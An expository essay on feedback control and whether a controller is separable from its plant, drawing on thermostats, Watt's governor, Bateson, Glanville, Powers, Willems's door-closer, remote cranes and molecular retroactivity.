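# Whether a remote or automatic controller can be separated from what it controls

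## What it means to control something, and three ways of being separate

To control something is to act on it so that some quantity stays near a wanted value or follows a wanted course. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, a driver controls the speed of a car, and a crane operator controls the height of a container. In each case, we can ask whether the controller and what it controls are two things or two parts of one thing. The question is harder when the controller is far away, or is a machine acting for somebody else, because it then looks detached, unlike a driver gripping a steering wheel.

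Engineers, biologists, philosophers and theorists of government have each answered part of the question. When a controller and the thing it controls act on each other, they form one system, but the controller is still a distinct part of that system with its own function. The boundary between the system and its surroundings depends on who is observing it and for what purpose. A person who delegates a task to a distant agent or a machine is still acting.

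### A thermostat and an open window

A room in winter has a heater and, on the wall, a thermostat set to 20 degrees. The thermostat contains a thermometer and a switch. When the air around it cools to 19.5 degrees, the switch turns the heater on. When the air reaches 20.5, the switch turns the heater off, the room slowly cools, and the cycle starts again. If someone opens a window, the temperature falls faster, so the heater comes on sooner and stays on longer, and the room remains near 20 degrees as long as the heater can supply more heat than the window lets out.

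The *controller*, here the thermostat, is the part that acts to keep some quantity near a desired value. Engineers call the thing being controlled the *plant*, which here includes both the heater and the room. In the textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini treat a household furnace and the house it heats together as the plant because the two are so closely connected. They keep the word "controller" for the component that works out what signal to send.

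The *reference value* is the value the controller tries to maintain, 20 degrees in this room. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes the controlled quantity away from the reference value. The open window is one, and a University of Illinois lecture also lists the weather and the number of people in the house. The thermostat holds steady only the temperature at the thermostat itself. The textbook describes a kitchen renovation that put new ovens against the other side of the thermostat's wall. On cold days when dinner is baking, the ovens warm the thermostat and one author's study gets very cold.

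The *state* of a system is the set of facts about it at one moment that, with its later inputs, determine what it does next. The state of a heated room includes more than its temperature, because at exactly 20 degrees the room may be getting warmer or cooler, depending on whether the heater is on. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby describes a similar problem with a pendulum in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An experimenter pulls a 40-centimetre pendulum 30 degrees to one side and lets it go. A quarter of a second later it is at 10 degrees, and a quarter of a second after that it is at 24 degrees on the other side. But if the experimenter holds it at 10 degrees and releases it from there, it gets only as far as 3 degrees in the same time. The same angle can lead to different motion, so the pendulum's state must also include its velocity. In the heated room, the missing fact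 is the position of the thermostat's switch, so anyone who wants to predict the room's temperature has to look at the controller too.

That leaves the *boundary*, the line between a system and its surroundings. A thermostat is an outside influence if the boundary encloses only the room and the heater, but it is part of the system if the boundary encloses all three, leaving the weather and the person who set the dial outside. *control systems lec1* (2024), a set of lecture notes from the University of Technology, treats an ordinary electric switch as a complete control system and excludes the person flipping it "by definition", which means that someone chose where to put the boundary.

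### Control with and without feedback

Suppose the owner replaces the thermostat with a timer that runs the heater from six to nine every morning. The owner picked those hours so that the room would be at about 20 degrees by breakfast, and on an average day it is. But the timer receives no signal from the room, so if the window is open, the heater runs for the same three hours and the room is cold at breakfast. Engineers call control without this feedback open-loop control.

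With the thermostat, the controller's action changes the plant, and that change alters the controller's next action, forming a *feedback loop*. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary for Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, defines feedback as two or more systems connected so that each influences the others, which makes their behaviour strongly dependent on one another. This definition does not single out one system as the controller. The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville went further, arguing that the room controls the thermostat as much as the thermostat controls the room.

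Franklin and his co-authors put numbers on the difference feedback makes, using a car's cruise control. In their simplified car every degree of throttle is worth 10 miles per hour, and every 1% of uphill slope costs 5. If *u* is the throttle angle, *w* the slope in per cent and *y* the speed, then

*y* = 10*u* − 5*w*.

An open-loop controller takes the reference speed *r*, divides it by 10 and sets the throttle there. The speed is then *r* − 5*w*. With the reference at 65, the car does 65 on the flat and 60 on a 1% slope. A feedback controller reads the speedometer instead and sets the throttle at ten times the shortfall, so that *u* = 10(*r* − *y*). Putting this into the first equation gives

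*y* = (100*r* − 5*w*) / 101.

The same slope now slows the car by only 5/101, or about a twentieth, of a mile per hour. On the flat, the car now settles at 64.4 miles per hour rather than 65, but the designer can remove that error by setting the reference slightly high.

The equations also show what happens when the car itself changes. If the engine wears until a degree of throttle produces 9 miles per hour instead of 10, the speed on the flat drops from 65 to 58.5 under open-loop control, but by less than 0.1 mile per hour under feedback. The open-loop controller works well only if its designer knew the plant exactly and the plant doesn't change. Feedback allows a much looser match between controller and plant, because the controller keeps responding to what the plant does.

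These sums leave out time, so they don't show the trouble feedback can cause. A controller that corrects too strongly can overshoot, correct the overshoot, and overshoot again. A familiar example is the squeal of a public-address system when its microphone picks up its own loudspeakers. A timer may leave a room cold, but it cannot cause this kind of oscillation.

### The steersman

Feedback devices are much older than any theory of them. Ancient craftsmen used a float valve to keep a vessel of wine full as guests dipped their cups into it, and the same device fills the tank of a modern toilet. Around 1788 James Watt fitted a steam engine with a governor, a pair of spinning balls that rise as the engine speeds up and, through levers, close the steam valve. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, cybernetics began by generalising from such machines as far as possible. It traces this step to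 a 1943 paper in which the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that one analysis of purposeful behaviour could cover servomechanisms, animals and people.

The field had no name until the summer of 1947. Wiener (1948) recalls in *Cybernetics* that he and his colleagues coined one from the Greek *kybernetes*, meaning "steersman", because every existing term leaned too far towards one discipline or another. He defined the field's subject as "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal". The name also acknowledged the first significant paper on feedback mechanisms, which James Clerk Maxwell published in 1868. That paper was about governors, and "governor" comes from the same Greek word by way of Latin. The word's political sense is also old. Plato compared ruling people to steering a ship, and in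 1834 the physicist André-Marie Ampère used the French *cybernétique* for the science of government.

Communication belongs in the definition because a controller that acts at a distance needs information about the result. Wiener's example is a railway signalman who pulls levers in a tower to move signals and switches down the line. A switch may have frozen, or snow may have bent a signal arm, so he can't safely assume that each lever has worked. Every switch and signal therefore has a telltale in the tower that shows its actual position. Without the telltales, he would have no more feedback than the heater's timer. They make him part of a feedback loop even though he never touches the rails.

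Wiener thought of the body in the same way. A person picking up a pencil needs continuous information about how far the hand still has to go. A patient whose nerves no longer carry that information, and who has no substitute such as sight, cannot pick up the pencil. Wiener concluded that some of the most characteristic activities of the nervous system can be understood only as circular processes, which run out through the muscles and back in through the senses. On this view, the brain is still a distinct organ, but studying it alone cannot explain the movement.

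### Three senses of "separate"

A controller can be separate from what it controls in at least three senses, and it can be separate in one sense but not another. A steersman stands on the ship he steers, feels it roll and may drown if it sinks. A signalman seems more separate because he directs trains from a tower away from them.

Two parts are *separate in place* if they are located apart and joined only by a link, such as a rod, a wire or a radio signal. The degree of separation varies. In the float valve, a single piece of apparatus senses the water level and shuts off the flow, while a wall thermostat may be a floor away from its furnace.

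A part is *separate in behaviour* from another if someone can predict or redesign it without taking the other into account. Ashby tests the predicting half by starting the whole system from states that differ only in the condition of the other part. If the first part does the same thing next each time, the other has no immediate effect on it. The heater's timer passes this test because it clicks on at six whether the room is warm or freezing. The room fails because what it does next depends on whether the timer has switched the heater on. Separateness in behaviour can therefore hold in only one direction, and in such a case Ashby says that one part "dominates" the other. A thermostat and its room are not separate in either direction, because each affects what the other does next.

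Redesigning one part without the other is easier with a thermostat than with a timer. The same thermostat works tolerably in a draughty cottage or a well-insulated flat, whereas a timer needs new hours for each. Feedback ties the two parts closely together while they run, and this lets the designer of one know less about the other, as the cruise-control figures showed. The designer still needs to know something about the other part, because a heater too weak for its house will fail whatever thermostat is fitted.

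A party is *separate in responsibility* if it is not answerable for what the other part does. This sense applies to people and organisations, not to devices. A landlord who sets a thermostat to 12 degrees in January is answerable for the cold, even though the thermostat switches the heating on and off.

Remotely operated cranes illustrate the difference between these senses. *Remotely controlled quay cranes*, by Holmgren, a product manager at the manufacturer ABB, describes the first remotely operated crane for unloading ships to enter commercial service, at Manzanillo International Terminal in Panama. In the first phase, the operator worked with cameras from a fixed cabin on the crane's leg. The control station is now in a room in the terminal's office area. Maritime Reporter (2012) described plans for a terminal in Rotterdam whose cranes would have no driver's cabin. CGTN's *The Port's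 'Playstation'* (2025) shows operators at the Yangshan terminal in Shanghai working in a quiet room with blackout curtains, moving containers in real time at a quayside far away.

These operators are separate from their cranes in place but not in behaviour. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Remotely Operated Crane, Busan Container Terminal (BCT)* describes a crane in South Korea whose operator watches the load from several angles on closed-circuit cameras. By Ashby's test, the operator and the container depend on each other. If the container swings left instead of right, the operator moves the lever differently, and if the operator moves the lever differently, the container moves differently too. Moving the operator off the crane keeps this mutual dependence and adds a dependence on the cameras and the connection.

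Responsibility follows neither of these. Suppose a container comes down on a truck. If the operator misjudged the height, he is responsible, just as he would be in a cabin overhead. If a brake failed because the port skipped an inspection, the port is responsible, even though the operator held the lever. At Busan the operator also works from a loading sequence produced by an optimisation process, and if the sequence was at fault, an operator who followed it competently may bear little responsibility. An investigator would want to know who held the lever, who maintained the brake and who approved the sequence. The operator's distance from the crane would matter much less, unless it caused the accident through a delayed picture or a lost signal. In that case, whoever decided to put the operator there would also have to answer for that decision.

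## The feedback loop, and whether any part of it is in charge

A chemist has a tank of liquid that gives off heat as it reacts, and the hotter the liquid gets, the faster it reacts. At one temperature the reaction's heat exactly balances the heat that escapes through the walls, and the chemist wants to keep the tank there. Let *x* be the number of degrees by which the liquid is too hot, and *u* the heating (or, if negative, the cooling) that a controller supplies. In simple units the tank behaves like this:

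d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u*.

The left-hand side is the rate at which *x* changes. With the controller off, *u* is zero and the error grows at a rate equal to its own size. A tank that starts one degree too hot is twenty degrees too hot after three units of time.

Now connect a controller that measures the error and supplies three times as much cooling, so that *u* = −3*x*. Putting this into the first equation gives

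d*x*/d*t* = *x* − 3*x* = −2*x*.

The error now shrinks. An error of one degree falls to about a seventh of a degree after one unit of time and to less than three thousandths after three. Neither part does this alone. The tank runs away without the controller, and the controller is a rule for turning a measurement into cooling, so it does nothing until there is something to measure. The factor of 3 is also not always large enough. With a stronger reaction, d*x*/d*t* = 4*x* + *u*, the same controller gives d*x*/d*t* = *x*, and the tank still runs away.

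A recording of the cooling from that successful run could not replace the controller. If the chemist plays it back on a second tank that starts 1.1 degrees too hot, nothing responds to the extra tenth of a degree, which grows to two degrees in three units of time.

Some cyberneticians concluded that the loop as a whole does the controlling, and that calling one part of it "the controller" is only a habit of speech. One of their examples was the steam-engine governor.

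### How the governor works

Watt's governor has a vertical spindle. A belt or gears connect it to the engine's main shaft, so the spindle turns faster whenever the engine does. Two hinged arms hang from the top of the spindle, each with a heavy ball at its end. As the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards. The arms pull on a collar that slides along the spindle, and a lever connects the collar to a valve in the steam pipe, so the valve narrows as the balls rise.

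Each speed has its own height. If *ω* is the spindle's speed in radians per second and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, the balls circle at a depth

*h* = *g* / *ω*²

below the hinge, ignoring the weight of the arms and the collar. At 60 turns a minute that is about 25 centimetres. At 66 turns it is about 20.5, so a tenth more speed lifts the balls by more than 4 centimetres, which is plenty to move a valve.

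Suppose the engine drives a row of looms and a worker disconnects one. The engine has less to push against and speeds up. The balls rise, the collar slides, and the lever narrows the valve. Less steam reaches the cylinder, so the engine slows, the balls sink a little and the valve reopens a little. In a well-proportioned governor these swings die away. The engine then runs slightly faster than before, because the valve has to stay narrower and only a faster spindle will hold the balls high enough to keep it there. An engineer can choose a different speed by adjusting the linkage. (The philosopher Tim van Gelder later used the governor to argue that a controller needs no internal model of what it controls, which is a separate question.)

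### The argument that no part is in charge

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1972) discussed the governor in an essay about alcoholism in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*. He observed that a sober alcoholic tends to believe that one part of him, his will, should be able to command the rest. Alcoholics Anonymous asks its members to begin by admitting that they are powerless over alcohol. Bateson thought this was the more accurate view of a person, and he used cybernetics to defend it.

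Bateson argued that a governor is essentially a sense organ. It receives the difference between the engine's actual speed and its preferred speed, and converts that difference into a message to the fuel supply or a brake. What the governor does depends on the engine's speed, which depends in turn on what the governor did earlier. Whether the engine settles or oscillates depends on every link in the circuit, not just the governor. Bateson concluded that no part of such a system can have "unilateral control" over the rest, and that "governor" is a misnomer if it suggests otherwise.

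Bateson applied the same reasoning to a man felling a tree with an axe. The man adjusts each stroke to the cut left by the previous one. The correction runs from the tree to his eyes, brain and muscles, then to the axe and back to the tree, and Bateson held that this whole circuit does the correcting. He said much the same of a blind man and his stick. In his view, someone who says "I cut down the tree" credits one part of the circuit with what the whole circuit did.

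Bateson's premises are true, and so is his conclusion if we take "unilateral" seriously. But a controller with unilateral control would be a poor one. The heater's timer acts on the room but is unaffected by it, so it cannot compensate for an open window. A governor works by responding to the engine, so its dependence on the engine is hardly a reason to deny that it is the part that regulates.

Glanville (1982) drew a stronger conclusion in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes*. He pointed out that the thermostat switches the heating, but the air temperature switches the thermostat, and the air temperature depends partly on the heating. So the heating "at least partially controls the thermostat", and which part we call the controller depends on our point of view. Thirty years later, in *A (Cybernetic) Musing*, Glanville left out the "partially" and wrote that the controlled part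 controls the controller, and that control lies between the elements, not in any one of them.

Glanville also distinguished two meanings of "control": restricting what others can do, as a dictator does, and keeping a balance together, as the parts of a heating system do with its temperature. He thought early cybernetics had described the second kind in terms of the first. Its use of the word "feedback" made the return half of the circle sound like a minor addition, one that normally uses negligible energy.

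### Finding out what a loop controls

Bateson and Glanville are right that the influence runs both ways, but it takes a further argument to conclude that "neither is the controller", or that "both are". A mug of hot tea warms a small cold room while the room cools the tea, yet neither controls anything. Mutual influence is too common to show where there is control, or who has it.

William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, used a stricter test, which was to disturb a quantity and see whether something acted to cancel the change. In *Living Control Systems*, the psychologist Richard Marken similarly defines control as acting to achieve a result despite disturbances that would otherwise prevent it. The temperature of a room with a thermostat passes Powers's test, because the heater makes up for the heat lost through an open window.

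If someone disturbs the switch instead, by wedging it in the "on" position with a matchstick, the room warms past 20 degrees to 25 or more, and nothing in the room removes the matchstick.

Powers and his critics argued over this comparison in *Continuing the Conversation*, an American Society for Cybernetics newsletter founded in 1985 for people interested in Bateson's ideas. In spring 1987 Michael Yocum, a psychotherapist who admired much of Powers's work, complained that Powers wrote about how behaviour controls perception and forgot that perception also controls behaviour. Yocum wrote that control is "partial and ultimately reciprocal" all the way round the circle, and suggested that "influence" might be a better word.

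Powers's wife and collaborator, Mary Powers, answered in the next issue with a passage from one of her husband's drafts. Powers wrote that if something disturbs a perception, we change our actions until the perception is right again, but if something disturbs our actions, the inanimate world does not change our perceptions so as to restore the actions. Philip Runkel, who was defending Powers in the same issue, saw it differently. He told Yocum that causation in the loop is circular, that any feature of it controls a later one, and that Powers could hardly disagree.

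Powers answered "no" a little too quickly. If someone flicks the thermostat's switch on without wedging it, the room warms until the switch clicks off again, so the loop does undo the change. Similarly, suppose a driver using the cruise control from the previous section rests a foot on the pedal and adds one degree of throttle. The car gains speed, the controller eases off, and the throttle ends up only a hundredth of a degree wider than before. Anyone who tried only this disturbance would conclude that the throttle was under control.

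When the car climbs a 1% slope, it barely slows, but the throttle opens by almost exactly the extra half degree needed to cancel the slope and stays there until the slope ends. The loop therefore holds the speed steady against both the foot and the hill, but the throttle only against the foot. Likewise, the thermostat's switch is on for more of each hour in cold weather, and nothing restores its mild-weather pattern.

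So if we vary the disturbance, the test separates the quantity that stays constant from the action that changes to keep it constant. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, wrote that control systems "do not control their actions: they vary them". A driver who held the steering wheel in one position instead of keeping the car in its lane would soon go off the road. Bateson's woodcutter also varies his strokes. He changes his aim when a knot deflects the axe, and the tree still comes down, but the tree does nothing to correct the stroke if someone jogs his elbow.

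### Small signals and large flows of energy

The test identifies what a loop controls but not which part is the controller, because removing any part of the loop would end the control. To identify the controller, Powers offered an argument about amplification in a short note of February 1988.

Join two boxes in a ring. The upper box compares a reference value *r* with the lower box's output *p*, multiplies the difference by a number *K*, and sends out the result, *a*. The lower box adds a disturbance *d* to *a* and multiplies the sum by *E*. In a heated house, *p* would be the temperature and *a* the heating. With the signs arranged so that the feedback opposes changes,

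*a* = *K*(*r* − *p*) and *p* = *E*(*a* + *d*).

Solving the two equations together gives

*p* = (*KEr* + *Ed*) / (1 + *KE*) and *a* = (*Kr* − *KEd*) / (1 + *KE*).

The table shows what happens for different values of *K* and *E*.

| *K* | *E* | Lower box's output, *p* | Upper box's output, *a* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50*r* + 0.50*d* | 0.50*r* − 0.50*d* | Neither box controls the other's output |
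| 100 | 1 | 0.99*r* + 0.01*d* | 0.99*r* − 0.99*d* | The upper box keeps *p* close to *r* |
| 1 | 100 | 0.99*r* + 0.99*d* | 0.01*r* − 0.99*d* | The lower box keeps *a* close to −*d* |
| 100 | 100 | 1.00*r* + 0.01*d* | 0.01*r* − 1.00*d* | Each box controls the other's output |

Every row involves mutual influence, but only some have a controller. Powers put living things in the second row because, he argued, organisms amplify what they sense, whereas the inanimate world usually passes on less than it receives. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Powers' Definition of Control* adds that control is then a matter of degree, since *K* can exceed *E* by a little or a lot.

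Yocum's word "reciprocal" fits only the bottom row. The psychiatrist Roger Pitman described such a case in the same 1987 issue of the American Society for Cybernetics newsletter. A parent gives a child chocolate syrup for picking up his toys. The child tidies to get the syrup, and the parent gives it to get the toys picked up. Pitman concluded that each controls the other. Both the parent and the child have a result in mind and the means to pursue it, while a room has neither.

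A difficulty with the algebra is that the sizes of *K* and *E* depend on the units. In the cruise-control example, *K* is 10 degrees of throttle per mile per hour of shortfall, and *E* is 10 miles per hour per degree of throttle, so the car seems to control the throttle as strongly as the controller controls the car. If the throttle is measured in tenths of a degree, *K* becomes 100 and *E* becomes 1, although nothing about the car has changed.

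Powers suggests a remedy elsewhere in the book, when he measures a variable as a fraction of its full range. Suppose the throttle opens by at most ten degrees and the car's top speed is 100 miles per hour. A shortfall of one mile per hour, a hundredth of the speed range, opens the throttle completely. But the throttle must move through its whole range to take the car through its whole range of speeds. So the controller magnifies a change a hundredfold, while the car does not magnify it, whatever units are used.

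The physical reason for the difference is the source of the energy. Powers (1995), in *The origins of purpose*, contrasts a control system with a ball at the bottom of a bowl. A ball pushed up the side seems to resist because it rolls back, but it returns using only the energy the push gave it. A control system has its own energy supply and begins to use it before the disturbance has done much work on the system.

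His clearest example is a motor-driven gun barrel of the sort he knew from the war. To someone pushing down on it, the barrel feels as rigid as if set in concrete, because the motor opposes the push and responds to deviations too small to see or feel. If the power is cut, the barrel drops to the deck. Similarly, the balls in Watt's engine need only enough force to shift a valve, which regulates a flow of steam that can drive a mill. Glanville thought the small amount of energy in the feedback signal had led people to underrate the circle. On this account, that small amount is part of what makes one side of the circle the controller.

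The energy has to depend on the error, and a large amount of it is not enough by itself. Sunshine through a window can put more heat into a room than the heater does, and it affects the thermostat, but it doesn't increase when the room is too cold.

Most of this energy is not in the part we usually call the controller, which is also awkward for Powers. The steam comes from the boiler and the warmth from the heater, and engineers count both as part of the plant. So the argument from energy shows an asymmetry between the whole heating system and the room, but not between the thermostat and the heater. Powers accepted this, and in a longer paper of 1988 he wrote that in a control system "there is no 'controller'". Control arises when the whole system acts on its environment, although the environment does not control the system in return. This supports most of Bateson's point about the governor,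 but much less of Glanville's, because he claimed that the room controls the thermostat too.

### Who sets the reference value

The thermostat and the heater are both inside Powers's control system, but the thermostat is the part that compares the room's temperature with the reference value. Turning its dial from 20 degrees to 18 changes the room's temperature to match, while a two-degree change in the weather outside has little effect. Similarly, the operator of the gun could swing the barrel by turning a knob with two fingers, but nobody could move it by leaning on the barrel.

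In an exchange with the philosopher Ernst von Glasersfeld, printed in the newsletter in 1986, Powers said that a claim about control should state the agent, the object, the means and the goal. "The thermostat controls the room" can meet this requirement, because the thermostat uses the heater to keep the room's temperature at 20 degrees. Glanville's reverse claim has an agent, an object and a means, since the room acts on the switch by warming the thermometer. But it has no goal, because the room doesn't keep the switch in any particular position or pattern of positions when conditions change.

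But the householder chose 20 degrees, so if being in charge means deciding what the temperature should be, she is in charge rather than the thermostat. Yocum made a related objection in the summer of 1987. He wrote that machines always have their designers' purposes built into them, whereas living things have no designer, and their purposes arise from how they are organised and how they relate to the world around them. He thought Powers had carried over a habit of mind from engineering, and that locating a "control system" in the brain was little better than locating courage in the liver.

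For steam engines and heaters, this objection helps Powers more than it hurts him, because it explains how a device can have a definite reference value that the rest of its loop does not supply. The objection is stronger against his account of organisms. Powers held that we inherit some reference values, such as the right temperature for the brainstem and the right acidity for the blood, and acquire others through experience. The equations cannot establish this biological claim. Yocum cannot refute it by pointing out that the circuits run through the environment, either, because Powers's diagrams already show this.

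The householder is in a loop too. If she turns up the dial because she is shivering, the room's temperature has made her act, much as it makes the switch move. Bateson said that even a human governor in a social system has to adapt to information from that system and to the effects of his own past actions. So she doesn't have unilateral control either. But she passes the test that the room fails, because if a draught makes her cold, she will shut the window, turn up the heating or put on a jumper, whichever it takes to get warm again.

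## When a controller can be physically detached from what it controls

A thermostat can be a floor away from its furnace because only a signal on a wire has to pass between them. A door closer, the metal arm that shuts a heavy door behind people, has to be bolted to the door because it works by pulling on it. In *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback* (1997), the control theorist Jan Willems used the door closer to argue that engineers picture control too narrowly when they think of a controller as something that receives measurements and sends out commands.

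### A door and its closer

A door-closer contains a spring, which pulls the door shut, and a damper, which stops it from slamming. Let *x* be how far the door is open, *x*′ its speed and *x*″ its acceleration. Two forces act on the door, a push *F* from a person and a force *C* from the closer. If the door has mass *M* and its hinges have no friction,

*Mx*″ = *C* + *F*.

The closer has some moving mass *m* of its own, a damper of strength *d* and a spring of stiffness *k*. The door pushes back on it with the force −*C*, so

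*mx*″ + *dx*′ + *kx* = −*C*.

Adding the two equations removes *C*:

(*M* + *m*)*x*″ + *dx*′ + *kx* = *F*.

The door swings past the closed position if the damper is weak and closes slowly if it is very strong. The weakest damper that prevents overshoot satisfies *d*² = 4(*M* + *m*)*k*, which engineers call critical damping. With *M* = 20, *m* = 1 and *k* = 84, in any consistent units, *d* is 84. A door released from one unit open is then 0.41 open after one unit of time, 0.09 after two and 0.02 after three. Willems recommends slightly less damping. At *d* = 67, the door closes sooner and overshoots by only about 1.5% of its original opening. A stiffer spring would also close the door faster, but people would have to push harder to get through.

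Willems thought it natural to call the door the plant and the door closer the controller. The desired value is "shut", and a person's push is the disturbance.

### Why the two parts share one state

The equations for the door and the closer are both second-order, meaning that the highest derivative in each is an acceleration. Each therefore has a state made up of a position and a speed, like Ashby's pendulum. While the door and the closer are separate, it takes four numbers to describe their states. Once they are bolted together, they share one position and one speed, so two numbers are enough and the combined system is also second-order.

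The fitter therefore has to match the positions and speeds of the two parts before joining them. If the door is half open and the arm is in its resting position, the bolt holes don't line up. If the holes line up but the door is moving at speed 1 while the arm is still, joining them jerks both to a speed of 20/21, as when a rolling railway wagon couples to a stationary one. Fitters avoid both problems by shutting the door and letting the arm come to rest.

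Two numbers are enough if the bracket is treated as perfectly rigid. Van Amerongen and Breedveld point out in *Modelling of Physical Systems for the Design and Control of Mechatronic Systems* that an engineer can also model a rigid joint as a very stiff spring. The door and the arm then have separate positions and speeds, so the whole system is fourth-order. This adds a fast vibration to the model that is usually of no interest, so it is often simpler to treat the two bodies as one. The number of numbers the pair needs therefore depends partly on the modeller's choice, but the door and the closer push on each other in either model.

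### Why neither force comes first

A real closer measures nothing, but its equation can be rearranged to look like a set of instructions: measure *x*, calculate −(*mx*″ + *dx*′ + *kx*), and apply that force to the door. The arithmetic is correct, but a device that worked this way would have to calculate acceleration from measured positions, which control engineers learn to avoid because it magnifies errors. If the position sensor had a ripple of 0.001 units at a frequency of 100 radians per unit of time, the ripple in the calculated acceleration would be 10,000 times larger, and the device would shake the door with a false force of up to 10 from this term alone.

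The instructions also imply that the door moves first and the closer then responds. If a door with a mass of 20 is released from rest at one unit open, the spring pulls with a force of 84 on the door and arm, which have a total mass of 21, so they accelerate towards the frame at 4. The door receives a force of 80, and the remaining 4 moves the arm. With the same closer on a door with a mass of 6, the acceleration is 12 and the door receives only 72. The closer and the opening are the same in both cases, so the force on the door differs because the doors have different masses.

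In the chemist's tank, the error set the cooling, which then changed the error. With the door, the force and the acceleration depend on each other at the same instant, so one has to solve both equations together.

Willems objected that control theory nevertheless requires an order of cause and effect. In mechanics it is natural to treat force as the input to both parts and motion as the result. A control diagram reverses this for the closer alone, so the same force is an effect in the closer and a cause in the other part, although the two play symmetrical roles. Many physical laws leave the order open. Zerz (2008), in *Behavioral Systems Theory*, notes that the law of a system generally admits several valid readings of what is cause and what is effect. With an electrical resistor, for example, one can impose a voltage and get a current, or impose a current and get a voltage. Willems wrote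 in *Remarks on Modeling Interconnected Systems* that such laws specify only which values can occur together.

### Control as interconnection

Willems built a theory of control on this idea. He defined the *behaviour* of a system as the set of all histories that its laws allow. The door alone allows any motion, provided that the right force *C* accompanies it. The closer alone also allows many combinations of motion and force. Once the fitter joins them, only histories that satisfy both laws are possible. If nobody is pushing, all of these end with the door shut. In this theory, controlling a plant means connecting it to a second system whose restrictions, added to the plant's own, leave only histories that somebody wants.

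In *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, Willems used two water tanks to show why a signal diagram cannot always describe such a connection. For each tank alone, it is reasonable to call the pressures at the ends of its pipes inputs and the flows outputs. Joining a pipe from one tank to a pipe from the other makes the two pressures equal, and whatever flows out of one pipe flows into the other. The joint therefore ties an input to an input and an output to an output, but a signal diagram only lets an output feed an input.

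Some restrictions are easy to write down, but no device could impose them. "Keep the door at *x* = 0 and exert no force on it" is consistent with the door's law as long as nobody touches the door. Once the law includes an outside force *F*, the restriction requires *F* to be zero, so it can hold only if nobody pushes. *Control in a behavioral context* (Belur, 2003) gives the condition that rules out such cases. Willems calls a connection *regular* if the controller's laws are independent of the plant's, and Belur proved that regular connections are exactly the ones that leave every outside disturbance free. The door-closer meets this condition, since a person can push with any force and the door will move accordingly.

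### Telling the controller from the plant

The combined equation contains the sum *M* + *m* = 21 but doesn't show that 20 of this belongs to the door. Willems kept the words "plant" and "controller", but he held that for such systems the distinction is justified only from an "evolutionary" point of view, where it becomes evident once we know how the combined system came to exist and what it was for. Here, someone hung a door, wanted it to shut by itself, and added a closer.

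Someone unfamiliar with the building could unbolt the arm from the door and see that the arm returns to its resting position by itself, while the door stays wherever it is left. The arm must therefore be what shuts the door, but this doesn't settle which part is the controller. If an engineer had a spring-loaded arm that snapped back too quickly, she might bolt a heavy slab to it to slow it down. With the same values for the slab and arm as for the door and its arm, the equation would be the same, but the slab would be the controller and the arm the plant. Willems seems to be right on this point.

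It is less clear that the door-closer controls anything in Powers's sense. A steady push of 8.4 holds the door open by a tenth of a unit for as long as the push lasts, and the closer does nothing further to shut it. It also has no energy supply and, like Powers's ball in a bowl, returns only the energy people put into it, here by opening the door. Willems deliberately included such devices and asked how much a controller without an energy source can achieve. His example shows that not everything engineers call a controller processes signals, but a follower of Powers could reply that a door-closer is just a well-chosen spring.

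### A motor, a sensor and a microprocessor

A motor on the hinge, a sensor that measures the opening, and a microprocessor on the wall can replace the closer. The sensor sends its measurement to the processor, which sends a command to the motor. The program may also add up past errors so that the motor can push harder and harder against someone who leans on the door. That running total is part of the processor's own state. If the motor and sensor add no state of their own, the whole system needs three starting numbers, two for the door and one for the total. A technician can switch the processor on with the total at zero, whatever the door is doing.

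The link can also fail without much harm. Willems observed that when a controller of this kind stops receiving its measurement, it can set its command to a default value, such as no force, and resume control later. A door closer whose bracket has come loose also leaves the door free to swing, but nobody can reconnect it until the arm and the door line up again.

According to van Amerongen and Breedveld, a mechanical or electrical power link always involves a pair of quantities, such as force and speed, whose product is the power passing through, whereas a signal link involves one quantity and the power is small enough to ignore. With critical damping, the door-closer's bracket carries energy in both directions. For the first half unit of time after the door's release, the arm pulls the door and gives it 5.4 units of energy. Then the force in the bracket reverses, and the door returns all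 of this energy as the damper brings it to rest.

One-way links take some engineering. An operational amplifier, a standard component for handling electrical signals, responds to the voltage at its input, but a voltage imposed on its output does not produce a matching voltage at the input. An ideal one would draw no current from the circuit it senses and be unaffected by the circuit it drives. Van Amerongen and Breedveld note that real amplifiers only approximate this, and need an external power supply to do so. A purely mechanical link can also be nearly one-way. Water pushes on the plug inside a screw valve, but friction in the thread prevents it from turning the handle, so an engineer can treat turning the handle as a one-way command to the valve.

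Willems called the signal picture extremely useful, and often a necessity for logic devices. He objected only to using it everywhere. Van Amerongen and Breedveld describe a case in which a purely functional description missed the fault. Dentists and surgeons use a valve that holds a gentle suction steady with a diaphragm and a spring. Under some conditions, it began to oscillate by itself. In the designer's account, the pressure moves the diaphragm, the diaphragm moves the valve, and the valve corrects the pressure. This account left out the air in the valve's chamber. When the engineers added the springiness of that air and the mass of the valve body to their model, the model oscillated too, at a frequency within 10% of the real one. An experienced craftsman then remembered that the workshop had discovered the importance of the chamber by trial and error long before.

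### What remote control needs from its link

Remote control therefore needs a link that carries signals with little back-action, meaning that the receiver has little effect on the sender through the link. Biologists who design molecular circuits face the same requirement, though their circuits have no wires. In *A Systems Theory with Retroactivity*, Del Vecchio, Ninfa and Sontag argue that standard control theory assumes a part's dynamics stay the same when it is connected to other parts, and that this assumption is unrealistic for many electrical, hydraulic, mechanical and biological systems. They call this back-action *retroactivity*.

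In a cell, a messenger molecule often delivers its signal by attaching to a receiver, and while attached it can't do anything else. Deshpande and Ouldridge (2017), in *High rates of fuel consumption are not required by insulating motifs*, measure this effect, called retroactivity, by how much the amount of free messenger changes when the receiver is connected. With the binding rates in their example and a fixed stock of 10 units of messenger, adding 10 units of receiver leaves 2.7 units free. If the cell makes and destroys the messenger continuously, the free amount can stay at 10, but this uses a lot of fuel, because replacing a single protein consumes thousands of the cell's fuel molecules.

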